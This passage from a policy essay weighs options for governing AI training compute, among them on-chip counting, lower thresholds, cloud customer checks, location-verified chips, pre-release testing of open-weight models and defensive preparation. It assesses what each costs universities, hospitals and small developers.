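Counting operations on the chip would cover machines that small actors own. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the capability of a 10²⁶-operation training run comes within the $1 million budget after two and a half years. On-chip counting could arrive in time only if algorithmic progress is close to the slowest estimates,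 and it would not cover the millions of chips already in use.

Ansari argues that, for companies and most private groups, such controls only need to cost more to break than the rules cost to obey. Governments have more resources, so inspectors would need to be able to find evidence of tampering afterwards. The scholar Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would require control over computing in general, which he considers unrealistic.

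### The options and their costs for small actors

#### Lower thresholds

The most direct response is to lower the thresholds as training gets more efficient. With a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 4.6 × 10²² after three to keep covering the same capability. At the October prices, 4.6 × 10²² FLOP costs about $100,000. University laboratories and young companies would then have to test models and report incidents as large developers do, and regulators would have far more developers to supervise. Ansari cites Puri's warning that simply lowering the thresholds would disrupt many legitimate academic and business projects.

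Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites, instead recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. That would exempt more small firms from the strictest duties and leave small-scale risks to other rules.

#### Customer checks

Customer checks place little burden on legitimate small actors if they apply only to large clusters, though these actors give up some privacy. The checks work best for countries that host the hardware. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, found in October 2023 that the six largest cloud companies offered GPUs in only 30 countries. Other governments had no local GPU data centres from these companies through which to enforce their rules. More countries probably have them now, but a small state still has little influence over a provider abroad.

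Barnett would go further and limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent from large, easily tracked data centres. This would stop chips from spreading to thousands of owners. But renting would cost more than buying for a laboratory that uses its GPUs day and night, and the laboratory could not train when providers had sold out, as they had in early 2026. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines would have to send them to a cloud or do without the newest chips.

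#### Hardware controls

Barnett also wants new chips to work only while their location can be verified. A large data centre could meet this requirement easily. A research group with one server would depend on a working connection and on whoever runs the verification system, and a fault could stop months of work. Small actors outside the United States would also worry that a foreign government might be able to disable equipment they had paid for. Ansari regards this loss of sovereignty as a political problem that better engineering cannot solve.

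The international regime Barnett describes would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms and decentralised training. Of the responses discussed here, only this one targets the access effect. It would be hard to enforce, and it would affect university researchers who want to make training cheaper because they cannot afford large clusters. It could also prevent other benefits that Kryś and colleagues mention. Decentralised methods could let hospitals or companies train a model together without sharing their data, and could reduce dependence on a few large companies.

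#### Duties on those who release weights

Downloading a model is usually faster than training one, so a government could also require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before publishing the parameters. It could delay or forbid the release of any model that failed. The rule would apply to only a few large developers, who are much easier to supervise than thousands of fine-tuning projects.

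The duties have to apply before release because little can be enforced afterwards. Barnett puts the size of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can verify that every copy has been deleted. A national rule also has limited reach because several of the best open-weight models come from China.

A broad ban on open-weight models would seriously harm small actors. The fine-tuning run for s1-32B, which cost about $20, would have been impossible without an open-weight base model. Independent researchers also need a model's parameters to study how it works. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers controlled access instead. That could preserve much safety research, but it would favour people at well-known institutions over hobbyists and new companies. A rule that applied only to models that failed specific tests would harm small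 actors much less, provided the tests were reliable.

#### Preparing defences

The remaining response is to accept that some capabilities will spread and use the leaders' advantage to prepare. Pilz and colleagues propose that large developers test their models for dangerous abilities and tell governments what they find. Software companies could then use the strongest models to find and repair security flaws before anyone can exploit them with weaker models. For biological risks, companies that make DNA to order could screen the orders, and governments could control certain laboratory equipment.

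These measures work regardless of how the attacker obtained the model. Governments, software companies and DNA suppliers pay most of the expense. Most small AI developers pay nothing, although a small biology laboratory might have to wait longer for DNA or prove its identity.

The main difficulty is that defenders may have little time. They might have several years if training from scratch were the only way to obtain a capability, but they have only months when a comparable open-weight model appears that soon. Software fixes also protect users only after they install them. In some fields, attack may also be easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. For such capabilities, they suggest that governments prepare restrictions on development and release before the capability appears.
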